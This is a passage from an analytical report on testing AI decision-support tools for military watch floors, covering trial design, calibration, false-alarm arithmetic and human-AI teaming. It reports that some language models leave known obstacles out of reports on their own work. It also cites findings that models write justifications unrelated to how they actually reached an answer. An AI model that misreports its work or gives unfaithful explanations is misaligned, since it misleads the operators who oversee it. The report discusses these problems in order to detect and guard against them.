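Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. A prototype that performs well for two weeks may still crash, violate security rules or become inaccurate when the data changes. DASH-3 is good evidence that this kind of software is worth developing, since a gap of 49 percentage points is unlikely to come entirely from the conditions, but the result does not justify putting any of these tools on a watch floor.

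### Measuring the crew and the tool together

The 97% and 48% scores are also limited because software and people produced their options separately. On a watch floor, a person accepts, changes or rejects the software's recommendation, and neither score predicts how that will turn out.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined this question across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. One study they discuss used the same procedure for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people with the AI were right 69% of the time, which was better than people alone (55%) but worse than the AI alone (73%). In identifying birds, people with the AI scored 90%, better than either people alone (81%) or the AI alone (73%).

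The same pattern appeared across the whole collection. The researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread, with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). They beat both when the people were stronger (*g* = 0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). The researchers suspect that people who are less accurate than the AI are also worse at telling when it is wrong.

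A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let *a* be the fraction of the tool's recommendations that are valid, *f* the fraction of bad ones that the crew fixes, and *w* the fraction of good ones that the crew spoils. The fraction of valid results after the crew's review is

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The crew's review improves on the tool alone only if the crew fixes more bad recommendations than it spoils good ones. This requires (1 − *a*)*f* to be greater than *aw*, where *a* is the share of the tool's recommendations that are valid, *f* is the share of bad ones the crew fixes, and *w* is the share of good ones it spoils. If 70% of the tool's recommendations are valid and the crew fixes half of the bad ones, it can spoil up to 21% of the good ones before its review does net harm. If 97% are valid, the limit is about 1.5%, because there are fewer bad recommendations to fix and more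 good ones to spoil.

Those experiments mostly predate modern language models. The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, since most of the experiments never measured the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. Still, this newer and almost entirely separate set of studies produced much the same pattern as the earlier one. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this part of the analysis was exploratory.

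Few of these experiments resemble a watch floor, and their results vary too widely for the averages to predict how a particular crew will do. They still give a good reason to measure how the crew performs with the tool, because the best tool in DASH-3 did far better than the people, and human review has tended to lower the score in that situation.

Software that outscores the crew using it should not necessarily decide alone, because the score covers only what the experimenters measured. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, it can be right to test only whether people do better with the tool than without it. But if a crew with the tool does much worse than the tool alone, the project has a problem to fix. The crew may be overriding good advice, or the display may hide the information they need to judge it.

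How people fit into the process can also matter as much as the software. Singh (2025) compared several arrangements of people and AI for classifying possible improvised explosive devices. Changing how the human took part significantly changed the results, even when technical performance was held constant. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore can't replace a trial in the arrangement the watch floor will use.

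### A test for one watch floor

The Pentagon has issued a manual and a guidebook for testing AI. Manuals set requirements and guidebooks help practitioners meet them, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which examines whether the intended users can do their work with a system under realistic conditions. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) covers the earlier stage, when engineers check the system as they develop it. But the Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the necessary methods and tools are "still emerging".

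A headquarters should run its own trial even if a central office has approved the software, because its data, procedures and people will be different. The plan below is one way to do it, using the lessons from DASH.

The crew has to do the task without the tool first, because without that baseline nobody will know what the tool changed. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts DASH, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a new capability "has got to be measured against something". The Air Force has since made the comparison quicker. According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, software in a DASH that followed MASH assessed runs with and without the companies' tools in real time.

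But if every crew does the baseline first, practice will make the tool look better than it is. A watch floor has several crews, so it can vary the order:

| Crew | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| A | Scenario 1 without the tool | Scenario 2 with the tool |
| B | Scenario 1 with the tool | Scenario 2 without the tool |
| C | Scenario 2 without the tool | Scenario 1 with the tool |
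| D | Scenario 2 with the tool | Scenario 1 without the tool |

Each scenario and each session now appears equally often with and without the tool, so neither an easier scenario nor a practised crew biases the comparison. Everyone needs enough time beforehand to learn the controls. The trial should use ordinary crews handling their usual radio calls and messages, since a tool that helps someone with nothing else to do may distract them on a busy night. The developers must not change the software during the trial, however useful their earlier changes were, because the results would then come from several different versions of the tool.

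**The team should define "valid" before anyone sees a result.** The published accounts of DASH-3 don't explain what made an option "viable and tactically valid". One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", so it would help to know whether an option that needed more work counted as valid. For an air task, the definition might require that the aircraft has enough fuel to reach the target, the weapon works in the forecast weather, every supporting unit is free at the right time, and the plan complies with the rules of engagement. An option that fails any of these is invalid, even if a planner could repair it in a minute. The team can record such repairs separately.

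Two experienced judges should then score the options independently, without knowing which came from software. Somebody has to rewrite all the options in the same format first, so that the layout doesn't reveal their source. If the judges often disagree, the definition needs revising. Scoring will be harder for the problems that Ohlund wants future experiments to use, because they have no perfect answer. Judges may then have to rank the options, or score the explanation of each one's trade-offs.

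**The trial should score the tool alone, the crew alone and the crew with the tool.** Scoring the tool alone takes little extra work, because the software can save its first-ranked recommendation before the crew sees it, and the judges can score that along with the crew's final decision. The project can then count how many bad recommendations the crew fixed and how many good ones it spoiled, which are the *f* and *w* in the formula above.

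**The trial should record how serious each error is.** A simple error rate would score ten plans that waste some fuel as worse than one that bombs a hospital. Three grades are probably enough: errors that cause delay, errors that make the mission fail, and errors that could kill the wrong people or break the law.

The most serious errors should also be the rarest, which makes them hard to test for. If *n* independent trials contain no such error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at the usual 95% confidence level). Sixty clean trials therefore can't rule out one serious error in 20 trials, and it takes about 300 to lower the limit to one in 100. Similarly, Ohlund's remark that the DASH-3 team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs) is reassuring only in proportion to how many outputs the team checked.

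Crews don't have time to work through hundreds of simulated problems, but the project team can run the tool on that many without a crew. The team can use old problems from the watch floor's records, provided that the developers did not use the same records to build the tool. Judges can then look specifically for the most serious errors.

The trial should use data in the state it normally reaches the watch floor, without a company's engineers cleaning it first. The organisers should then make some of it worse, for example by cutting a sensor feed, leaving a unit's position 12 hours out of date, entering a wrong ammunition count, or changing the weather after the tool has made its plan. The crew shouldn't know which problems contain these faults. The organisers should record how far the tool's validity falls, whether the display marks the missing or old data, and whether anyone notices. Warnings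 matter because a tool that gets slightly worse without one may be more dangerous than a tool that stops working.

Before the trial, the project has to decide how much better the crew must perform with the tool to justify going ahead, and how certain it needs to be of that improvement. Suppose the four crews handle 60 problems without the tool and 60 with it, and the judges find 36 valid decisions without it (60%) and 48 with it (80%). The improvement is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 36. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because results from the same crew are not fully independent.

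Whether that is good enough depends on the task. For drafts that a logistics officer will check anyway, it may be enough for the crew to be faster and no less accurate. For anything close to the use of force, a reasonable threshold might require the lower end of the interval to be above ten points, no grave errors in 300 replayed problems, and no large drop in accuracy when the data is poor. The example above would fail the first requirement, even though 80% against 60% looks like a large improvement. The project could then run more problems, improve the tool, or use it for a less dangerous task.

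The commander should approve these numbers in writing before the first session. After watching software produce ten plans in eight seconds, people will be tempted to change the target to fit the result, for example by deciding that four points is enough.

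## What operators need to know about how the tool produces its outputs

A tool that has passed its trial will still produce some bad outputs, and the people on shift have to recognise them. Rear Admiral BryerJoyner says the staff of the Navy's maritime operations centres must understand how AI tools develop their recommendations, according to GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*. The Naval Postgraduate School has a new master's degree in AI, but a watchstander needs much less than that. Five facts about each tool cover most of it, and they fit on a card beside the screen. This one is for an imaginary tool that looks for ships in satellite images:

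| Question | Answer for this tool |
|---|---|
| What data reaches it, and how old is the data? | Commercial satellite images, usually two to six hours old; no radar |
| What conditions did the developers build it for? | Open sea, daylight, ships longer than 30 metres |
| What does its score mean? | How well the image fits "ship" compared with the other labels; last month, 78% of detections scored at 90 were ships |
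| How does it usually fail? | It marks small islands as ships and misses ships moored side by side |
| What can it not know? | Who is aboard, where the ship is going, and anything that happened after the satellite passed |

Each tool needs its own card. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one military system often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. One of their examples, Palantir's MetaConstellation, runs image recognition on sensor feeds and language processing on text, sends alerts when data meets rules that users have set, and lets users ask questions in plain English. A false alert from such a system could come from a wrong detection, a misread message or a badly chosen rule, and each has a different remedy.

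### A classifier and an unfamiliar image

Suppose a satellite photographs a desert road. Software cuts the picture into small tiles, and the classifier turns the pixels of each tile into one raw number for every label it has. A common last step converts the raw numbers into scores that add up to 1. If *z*ₖ is the raw number for label *k*, its score is

*e*^*z*ₖ ÷ (the sum of *e*^*z* over all the labels)

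With raw numbers of 4 for "truck", 1 for "tank" and 1 for "building", the score for "truck" is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 0.91. The display draws a box on the road and labels it "truck, 91%".

This calculation only compares "truck" with the other labels on the list. If the object is a burnt-out bus and the list has no label for buses, the scores still add up to 1, and "truck" may still get most of the total. The score also doesn't measure how closely the picture resembles the ones the developers used for training. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier trained on winter or European scenes that has to find tanks in a desert. Another might be trained on sharp images but have only blurred ones to work with in combat. Classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, and the two researchers say armed forces generally lack tools to detect such failures automatically or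 warn the operator.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) uses overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany to show how a change of location can make a model less accurate. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in the other two places because the landscapes look so different. Operators can sometimes, but not always, see that a tool has become less accurate. If a tool that draws boxes around trucks starts drawing them on sand dunes, the error is obvious, but it is much less obvious when the tool stops marking real trucks.

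An empty patch of map is hard to interpret. There may be no trucks there, or the tool may have missed one because cloud covered the road, no satellite had passed recently, images were backlogged, or the truck's score fell just below the threshold. A display can help by shading the area the tool searched and showing when the image was taken. Without this, a tired crew may easily take "no detections" to mean that there are no trucks.

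### An optimiser and a wrong constraint

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco remember last-minute questions from real operations, including one about a ship that had just reported half of its launch cells (the tubes that hold its missiles) out of order. Suppose a plan needs 16 missiles and two ships carry 20 each, one to a cell. Ship A can be in position three hours before ship B. The optimiser has to find the plan that finishes the task earliest without any ship firing more missiles than it has working cells.

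The database still lists 20 working cells on ship A, so the optimiser assigns all 16 missiles to it. Ship A has only 10, so the plan is six missiles short.

Nothing on the screen shows that an input is wrong. The software has correctly solved the problem it received and may well label the plan "optimal". Running it again will not help, because it will use the same wrong number. The watchstander can catch the error only by knowing which facts the plan depends on and checking them with the ship.

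A wrong constraint can also rule out a good plan. If someone closed a block of airspace for an exercise and forgot to reopen it, the optimiser will route every helicopter around it. The crew will see a workable plan, with no sign that a faster one existed.

The software can help with both problems by solving again with slightly different inputs. If reopening the airspace would save 40 minutes, somebody should check whether it is still closed. The missile plan fails if ship A has fewer than 16 working cells, so the watchstander should ask whether it still has that many. A plan may depend on hundreds of such facts, but usually only a few are both critical and likely to have changed since the last report.

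### A language model and a missing report

When a watchstander asks a language model what a patrol boat did overnight, ordinary search software typically picks out the messages that seem relevant and passes them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer one likely piece of text at a time.

The log contains three messages. The boat left harbour at 01:10, radar lost it at 02:40, and a guard saw it at the pier at 04:15. The model might write that the boat "turned back in worsening weather and was alongside by 04:15". Boats often turn back because of weather, so this is a likely sentence, but none of the messages mentions the weather.

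The search can also fail before the model writes anything. If the 02:40 message used the boat's hull number and the search looked for its name, the model never receives the message. The answer will then describe an uneventful trip and leave out the 95 minutes when nobody knew where the boat was. To catch this, an operator needs to see which messages the search found.

Models differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 59% gives a wrong answer to 59 of every 100 questions that it fails to answer correctly, and declines or partially answers the other 41.

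OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has that rate at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, has a rate of 55%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, each have a rate of only 4%.

A model with a high rate can still know a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it got right. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses at 59% of the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and guesses at 4% of the rest. The first gives about 12 wrong answers. The second gives two but leaves 48 questions without a full answer. The first may be more useful for drafting a background briefing that someone will check, but the second is probably safer for answering a question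 at three in the morning.

The rate can also change sharply when a supplier updates its model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, it rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A crew should therefore be told which model and version it is using, and when either changes.

Suppliers' own figures may look quite different. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement that the page first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later, on the same day, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. The 51% figure almost certainly comes from a test that counts something different, so neither rate is comparable with it. An error rate measured across all answers will be far lower than one measured only across questions the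 model failed.

Artificial Analysis tests recall of general facts, whereas a watch-floor model mostly works from messages that the software gives it. The best measure for a crew is a local test, in which someone writes 50 questions about old logs that the logs don't answer, and counts how often the model's output states that the answer isn't there.

### What a language model leaves out

Omissions are harder to notice than fabrications because there is no sentence to check. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's finding in November 2026 that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, found a similar problem. Sol's score fell by 14 points on one part of the firm's coding index, where it left out key facts more often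 than its predecessor.

A model on a watch floor might be asked to add up the fuel held by six units. If it can't open one unit's file, it might add up the other five and report the total without mentioning the file it couldn't open. The total would be correct for those five units, but it wouldn't answer the question, which was about all six.

Telling the model to "report any file you could not read" may help, but this relies on the same model to follow the instruction. A short conventional program can instead count the files and print "5 of 6 units included" beside the total. Wherever software can count the inputs, the display should show that count.

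Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favour narrow jobs for language models, such as preparing versions of a document for release to partner nations. A reviewer can compare the release version with the original line by line, which is not possible with an answer to an open question. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues worry about an all-purpose assistant that identifies units, analyses intelligence and sends commands to drones. If nobody has marked which of these tasks were tested, operators will tend to use the assistant for the untested ones too.

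### What a displayed 90% means

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the output is right. If a tool is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 outputs that it labels 90% are correct. The only way to find out is to keep the outputs, establish later which were right, and count. Suppose a crew does this for 400 detections:

| Score on screen | Detections | Correct | Share correct |
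|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| 75% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 90% | 200 | 140 | 70% |

This tool is overconfident, especially at its highest scores. One common summary of this error is the average gap between score and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of detections. For this tool, it is (100 × 5 + 100 × 15 + 200 × 20) ÷ 400, or 15 percentage points. The scores are still useful for deciding what to look at first, since detections with higher scores are right more often, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that nine in ten such detections are right.

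Engineers can often correct the confidence scores by rescaling them against recent results, so that this tool would show 70% where it now shows 90%. But the correction holds only while conditions stay the same, and it is only accurate on average. Suppose a tool labels every detection 90%, and is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 55% of the time in haze. If one image in eight is hazy, the tool is right exactly 90% of the time overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated in the monthly report even though it is wrong almost half the time in haze. The log should record the conditions so that someone can check the calibration separately for each.

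Operators also need to know what the percentage refers to. A course of action marked 90% might have a 90% chance of success, satisfy 90% of the planner's criteria, or resemble earlier plans that staff approved. Operators can't tell which from a number on a coloured bar alone.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues compare two ways of presenting a warning. The first gives a 90% chance of an uprising. The second says that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of the cases where three particular indicators appeared. The second is better because it lets the operator ask whether the indicators are present now, whether those cases were in countries like this one, and how many there were. Nine cases out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90%, but with only ten cases the true rate could easily be as low as 60%. Uprisings number in the hundreds at most, so a warning that depends on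 several indicators may be based on very few cases.

More data would not remove all of the doubt. A thousand tosses of a fair coin can show that heads comes up about half the time, but they don't help predict the next toss. An enemy's movements are even harder to predict because the enemy chooses them, and may choose whatever the other side seems not to expect. A ballistic missile's path follows well-understood physics, so a predicted impact point deserves far more trust than a predicted decision, even if both appear on the same map with the same score.

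### Why most alerts can be false

When a tool looks for something rare, most of its alerts can be wrong even if the tool is very accurate. Suppose a fleet's tool monitors 10,000 vessel tracks (each the recorded path of one vessel), of which 10 belong to smugglers. If it detects 90% of the smugglers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other vessels, it will correctly flag 9 smugglers and wrongly flag about 100 other vessels.

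| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other vessels | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

About 9 of the 109 alerts are true, or one in twelve. In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of tracks that are of interest), *d* the share of those that the tool detects and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is true is

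*db* ÷ (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The tool is still valuable because it cuts the search from 10,000 vessels to 109, and a vessel with an alert is about 80 times as likely to be a smuggler as one picked at random. But a watchstander who takes "90% detection" to mean that nine in ten alerts are real will be badly misled. Checking all 109 vessels at five minutes each would take about nine hours, which is most of a shift.

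To make the alerts more trustworthy, developers should usually focus on reducing false alarms. If the tool caught all ten smugglers instead of nine, with the same false-alarm rate, 9% of its alerts would be true, hardly more than before. If it still caught nine but raised false alarms on only 0.1% of the other vessels, nearly half of its alerts would be true.

The crew can get a similar improvement by searching where smugglers are more likely to be. If intelligence narrows the search to 500 tracks that include all ten smugglers, the same tool gives nine true alerts and about five false ones. Adding a second sensor also helps. If it is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first tool's, about eight smugglers and one other vessel would trigger both. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If both tools treat a switched-off transponder as suspicious, a fishing boat with a broken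 transponder will set off both.

The base rate also explains how a supplier can honestly report a much better figure. Developers often test on data with many examples of the target. If half of the 10,000 test tracks were smugglers, this tool would raise 4,500 true alerts and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be right. At sea, only 8% of the same tool's alerts are right. A confidence score set using the test data would be far too high for the same reason. Before accepting such a score, a project team should ask how common the target was in the test data.

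### What to put on the screen

A designer can add several kinds of information to an output, and each helps with a different problem.

| The screen shows | The operator can | But |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence score | Decide what to check first | It looks like a probability even if nobody has checked its calibration |
| The source and age of the data | Open the original or call the unit | Ten reports may all repeat one sighting |
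| Alternatives the software considered | See what the recommendation gives up | All of them may share the same error |
| A written explanation | Find a claim to check | It may not describe how the software reached the result |

The best place to start seems to be provenance, the record of where each item came from, when it was collected and what has happened to it since. It would have shown that ship A's cell count was old and that the weather was invented. But the display has to show the age of the observation, and many screens prominently show when they last refreshed, so a position report from yesterday looks current on a map that updated ten seconds ago.

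Provenance should also show when the evidence is uneven, because a dense cluster of reports may reflect where the sensors are rather than where the enemy is. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues point out that one sensor can produce a large volume of data from a single area, while a unit with poor communications hardly appears in the data. Some adversaries are also better than others at avoiding collection or planting false information.

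Alternative plans are most useful when they take different approaches. A planner considering sending aircraft, for example, can compare that with sending a ship or waiting until morning. The display should also show how narrowly the first plan beat the others. If it arrives half a minute sooner than the second, but the arrival times are uncertain by ten minutes, the ranking gives the planner no reason to prefer it.

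### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Written explanations are the most popular response to demands that AI recommendations be understandable, but the experimental results are discouraging. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

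An earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Probasco and colleagues cite as a warning to commanders, had a similar result. People judged reviews and answered questions from law-school entrance tests with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. Across the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected in 2024, explanations made no significant difference on average.

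A language model's explanation of its answer is also generated text, and may have little to do with what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed this by giving models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote plausible justifications that didn't mention the pattern. An operator could read such a justification carefully and still not learn why the model got the answer wrong.

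An optimiser can give better explanations, because the software can work out directly that it rejected ship B for arriving three hours late. That explanation describes the calculation accurately, but it won't show that the cell count was wrong.

None of these experiments took place on a watch floor, and most of the participants had no special knowledge of the subject and little at stake. An experienced planner might see through a bad explanation that would convince a volunteer in an online study. But the planner would also be reading it at night, with the radio going and other requests waiting, and it would be unwise to assume that expertise makes up for those conditions.

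The most useful explanation for a crew is probably a short list of facts they can check, such as "Ship A chosen: arrives 02:00, 20 working cells as of yesterday 18:00." The watchstander can see that the count is old and knows whom to call. A fluent paragraph about why ship A offers the best balance of speed and risk takes longer to read and is harder to prove wrong. A project can test this in its own trial by planting the same errors under both kinds of display and counting how many the crew finds with each.

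## Whether to treat the AI as a teammate or as a tool

Even a crew that reads the display correctly needs to know what else to expect from the software. A watchstander who thinks of it as a colleague may wait for a warning it wasn't designed to give, while one who thinks of it as a kind of map may never switch on its warnings.

Military writers often mix the idea of AI as a teammate with the idea of AI as a tool. Posey, a US Navy commander, urges the Navy to speed up "human-machine teaming" in its maritime operations centres, but wants tools that "augment, not replace, human judgment". A human-machine team can mean just the people and software that produce a result together. The dispute is over whether designers and crews should also treat the software as a member of the team.

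### The case for a teammate

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) begins with what people do when they work together well. Team members agree, usually without saying so, to pursue a common aim and to warn the others if they have to drop out, an agreement the paper calls the Basic Compact. They can also predict and redirect one another, and they maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

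The researchers saw common ground nearly break down at an Army exercise. A critical event appeared on the common operating picture, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether a member of staff had noticed it and had to call that person to check, which was an aide's job.

Their ten challenges extend these requirements to software. For example, it should show people what it is doing and about to do, and draw their attention to important changes without flooding them with messages. An alarm with a fixed threshold tends to go off too early, when it is a nuisance, or too late. Aircraft automation may correct for ice on a wing without alerting the pilots until it reaches its limit, and they must then take over unprepared.

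Klein and colleagues did not think any software of the time could fully meet these demands. They imagined that software might one day join a team as "a young child or a novice" can. Language models have since become far better at interpreting what people write, but that meets only some of the demands. A team member also has to signal when it can't do its part, which even the newest models don't always do.

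The US National Academies committee report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defends the word "teammate", arguing that it doesn't imply that the software is human-like, equal to people or outside their control. The report notes that people and animals make good teams, with each doing things the other can't. In the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's online discussion *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University similarly suggested considering machine teammates "as members of another species".

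The committee keeps the word mainly because it lets designers use decades of research on teams. Much of that research concerns shared mental models, which are team members' consistent understandings of the equipment, the task, how the team works and what each member knows and needs. For example, an intelligence watchstander who knows that the battle captain is about to route a helicopter through a valley will report a new air-defence radar there without being asked.

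Software can lack such a model and still communicate fluently. In one study the committee describes, a software agent joined a three-member team controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It could exchange messages in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what its human partners would need, so they had to ask for information, which delayed the processing of targets. The people gradually adopted the agent's way of working, and coordination broke down across the team. The researchers also found that a synthetic teammate could demonstrate good coordination and subtly coach the others.

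Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that as software becomes more capable, it becomes more important that it works well with people. They point out that more advanced airliners typically require longer pilot training than their predecessors. A watch floor that buys a more capable tool should probably expect to spend longer training its staff too.

### The case for a tool

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman considers the teammate metaphor a poor guide to design. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he asks designers to describe AI systems as "powerful tool-like appliances" rather than "intelligent autonomous teammates". Such tools can still combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. For example, a drone can hold its orbit or follow a route automatically while its pilot remains able to redirect it.

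Shneiderman argues against treating AI as a teammate in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from the book *Human-Centered AI*. One reason is that computers are never legally or morally liable, and the armed forces take responsibility and the chain of command seriously. Another is that making computers imitate people can waste what computers do best. The designers of one rescue robot had it describe its camera images to operators in text messages, although the images would have given more detail faster. A watch-floor assistant that describes the positions of 12 ships in a paragraph has the same flaw.

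Calling an AI a teammate also raises expectations. Shneiderman quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who wrote that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that the word encourages people to treat a robot as they would a human teammate and to react badly when it can't fill the role.

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, found a problem with a common definition of human-AI teaming, which requires people to perceive the AI as a teammate. This requirement separates teaming from ordinary use of a tool, but it also builds human characteristics into the definition of a computer's role.

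The tool view is weakest for software that acts before anyone chooses to use it. Shneiderman's examples include microscopes and bulldozers, which do nothing until somebody uses them. A program that sorts incoming reports influences what the crew will look at before they turn to it, and it may interrupt their other work. Comparing it to a microscope doesn't help a designer decide when it should interrupt.

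The two sides are closer than their language suggests. The National Academies committee opposes giving software human-like features, and Shneiderman doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates. They disagree mainly about how far software should adapt to the people around it. Suppose a low-priority alert arrives while the watchstander is coordinating an emergency evacuation. A designer who follows the teammate view might have the software detect the workload and hold the alert back, while one who follows the tool view would put every alert in the same list, in the same place.

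Holding it back would help the crew, unless the software misjudged the priority. Klein and colleagues themselves note that making software more adaptable may make it less predictable. The fixed list seems better for a crew's first tool, because people can learn how it behaves and the project team can test it.

### Who depends on whom

Coactive design avoids much of the argument over whether AI is a teammate or a tool. Designers start from a job that people and machines do together, and work out what each needs from the other. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that users must be able to see what automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned this into a method that requires each side to be able to observe, predict and direct the other well enough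 for the job.

The designer first breaks the job into steps and grades whether each participant could do each step reliably, unreliably, only in part, or not at all. The designer then looks for places where another participant could help. A dependency is "hard" if the job can't proceed without the help, and "soft" if the help is optional but improves the result, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain.

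Suppose a tool flags a tanker whose transponder has gone silent near an undersea cable. The tool can check thousands of tracks for silent transponders, which the watchstander could not do alone. But it can't find out why this one stopped, so the watchstander has to radio the ship or call the coastguard. Both are hard dependencies, because each does something the other can't. The watchstander may also know that a coastal receiver failed an hour ago, which could explain several silent ships at once. This is a soft dependency, because the tool works without that information but would work better with it.

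Solving one dependency can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog, who gets help navigating but now has to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a crew that hands the search for silent vessels to a tool needs some way to see that the tool is still running.

The table applies the three requirements to the tanker alert, in both directions:

| | The watchstander can | The software can |
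|---|---|---|
| Observe | See when the last signal arrived, which rule triggered the alert and whether the receivers are working | Detect whether anyone has opened the alert |
| Predict | Expect an alert for any vessel near the cable that stays silent for 30 minutes | Use the shift timetable to allow for alerts that would sit unread during a changeover |
| Direct | Dismiss the alert, recheck the vessel or keep it under watch | Repeat an unopened alert, then send it to the battle NCO |

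The software's column in the table is easy to overlook. The display at the Army exercise had nothing like that column's first entry, so the commander had to call. Yet everything in the table is ordinary engineering, and none of it depends on whether the crew thinks of the tool as a colleague.

Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide only the information needed for the dependencies they have chosen to support, since too much can be as big a problem as too little. They developed the method for robots, and their main example is a virtual robotics competition with 26 teams. It is a sensible checklist for a watch floor, but it has not been proven to improve decisions there.

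### How the label affects people

One of the few direct tests of whether the word "teammate" changes how people behave is 30 years old. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, had 56 students rank 12 items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged information with a computer and ranked the items again. The same formula always determined how the computer's ranking differed from the student's, and the computer's comments on the items were the same for everyone.

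The experimenters told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the other half that they were individuals working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count.

The team name had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured, but the shared evaluation had a large effect. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team, rated the same information more highly, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The difference in conformity, calculated from the published statistics, is about 0.9 standard deviations.

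A commander who tells the crew that they and the system will succeed or fail together may make them less ready to challenge its advice, even though that advice is no better than before. The word "teammate" may matter less, but the experiment can't rule out an effect. With 28 people on each side of the comparison, it would have missed a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

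In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants played a cooperation game in which they chose how much to contribute to a group that included a partner labelled as AI or human. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the partner's label did not. People felt slightly less pressure to go along with a partner labelled as AI. They considered the AI part of the team but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate, and most would not blame it for failures.

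Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, studied how people divide blame between teammates. In four studies of 296 to 602 people each, participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. It was unclear which member had caused it. Participants gave a human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, apparently because they saw the AI as having less freedom to act. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human.

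*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reviews the debate and sets out critics' worry that the teammate metaphor blurs responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues' results suggest a different danger, that the person nearest the software is blamed whether or not they deserve it. On a watch floor, that person could be a watchstander who only passed on the recommendation and had no authority to approve it.

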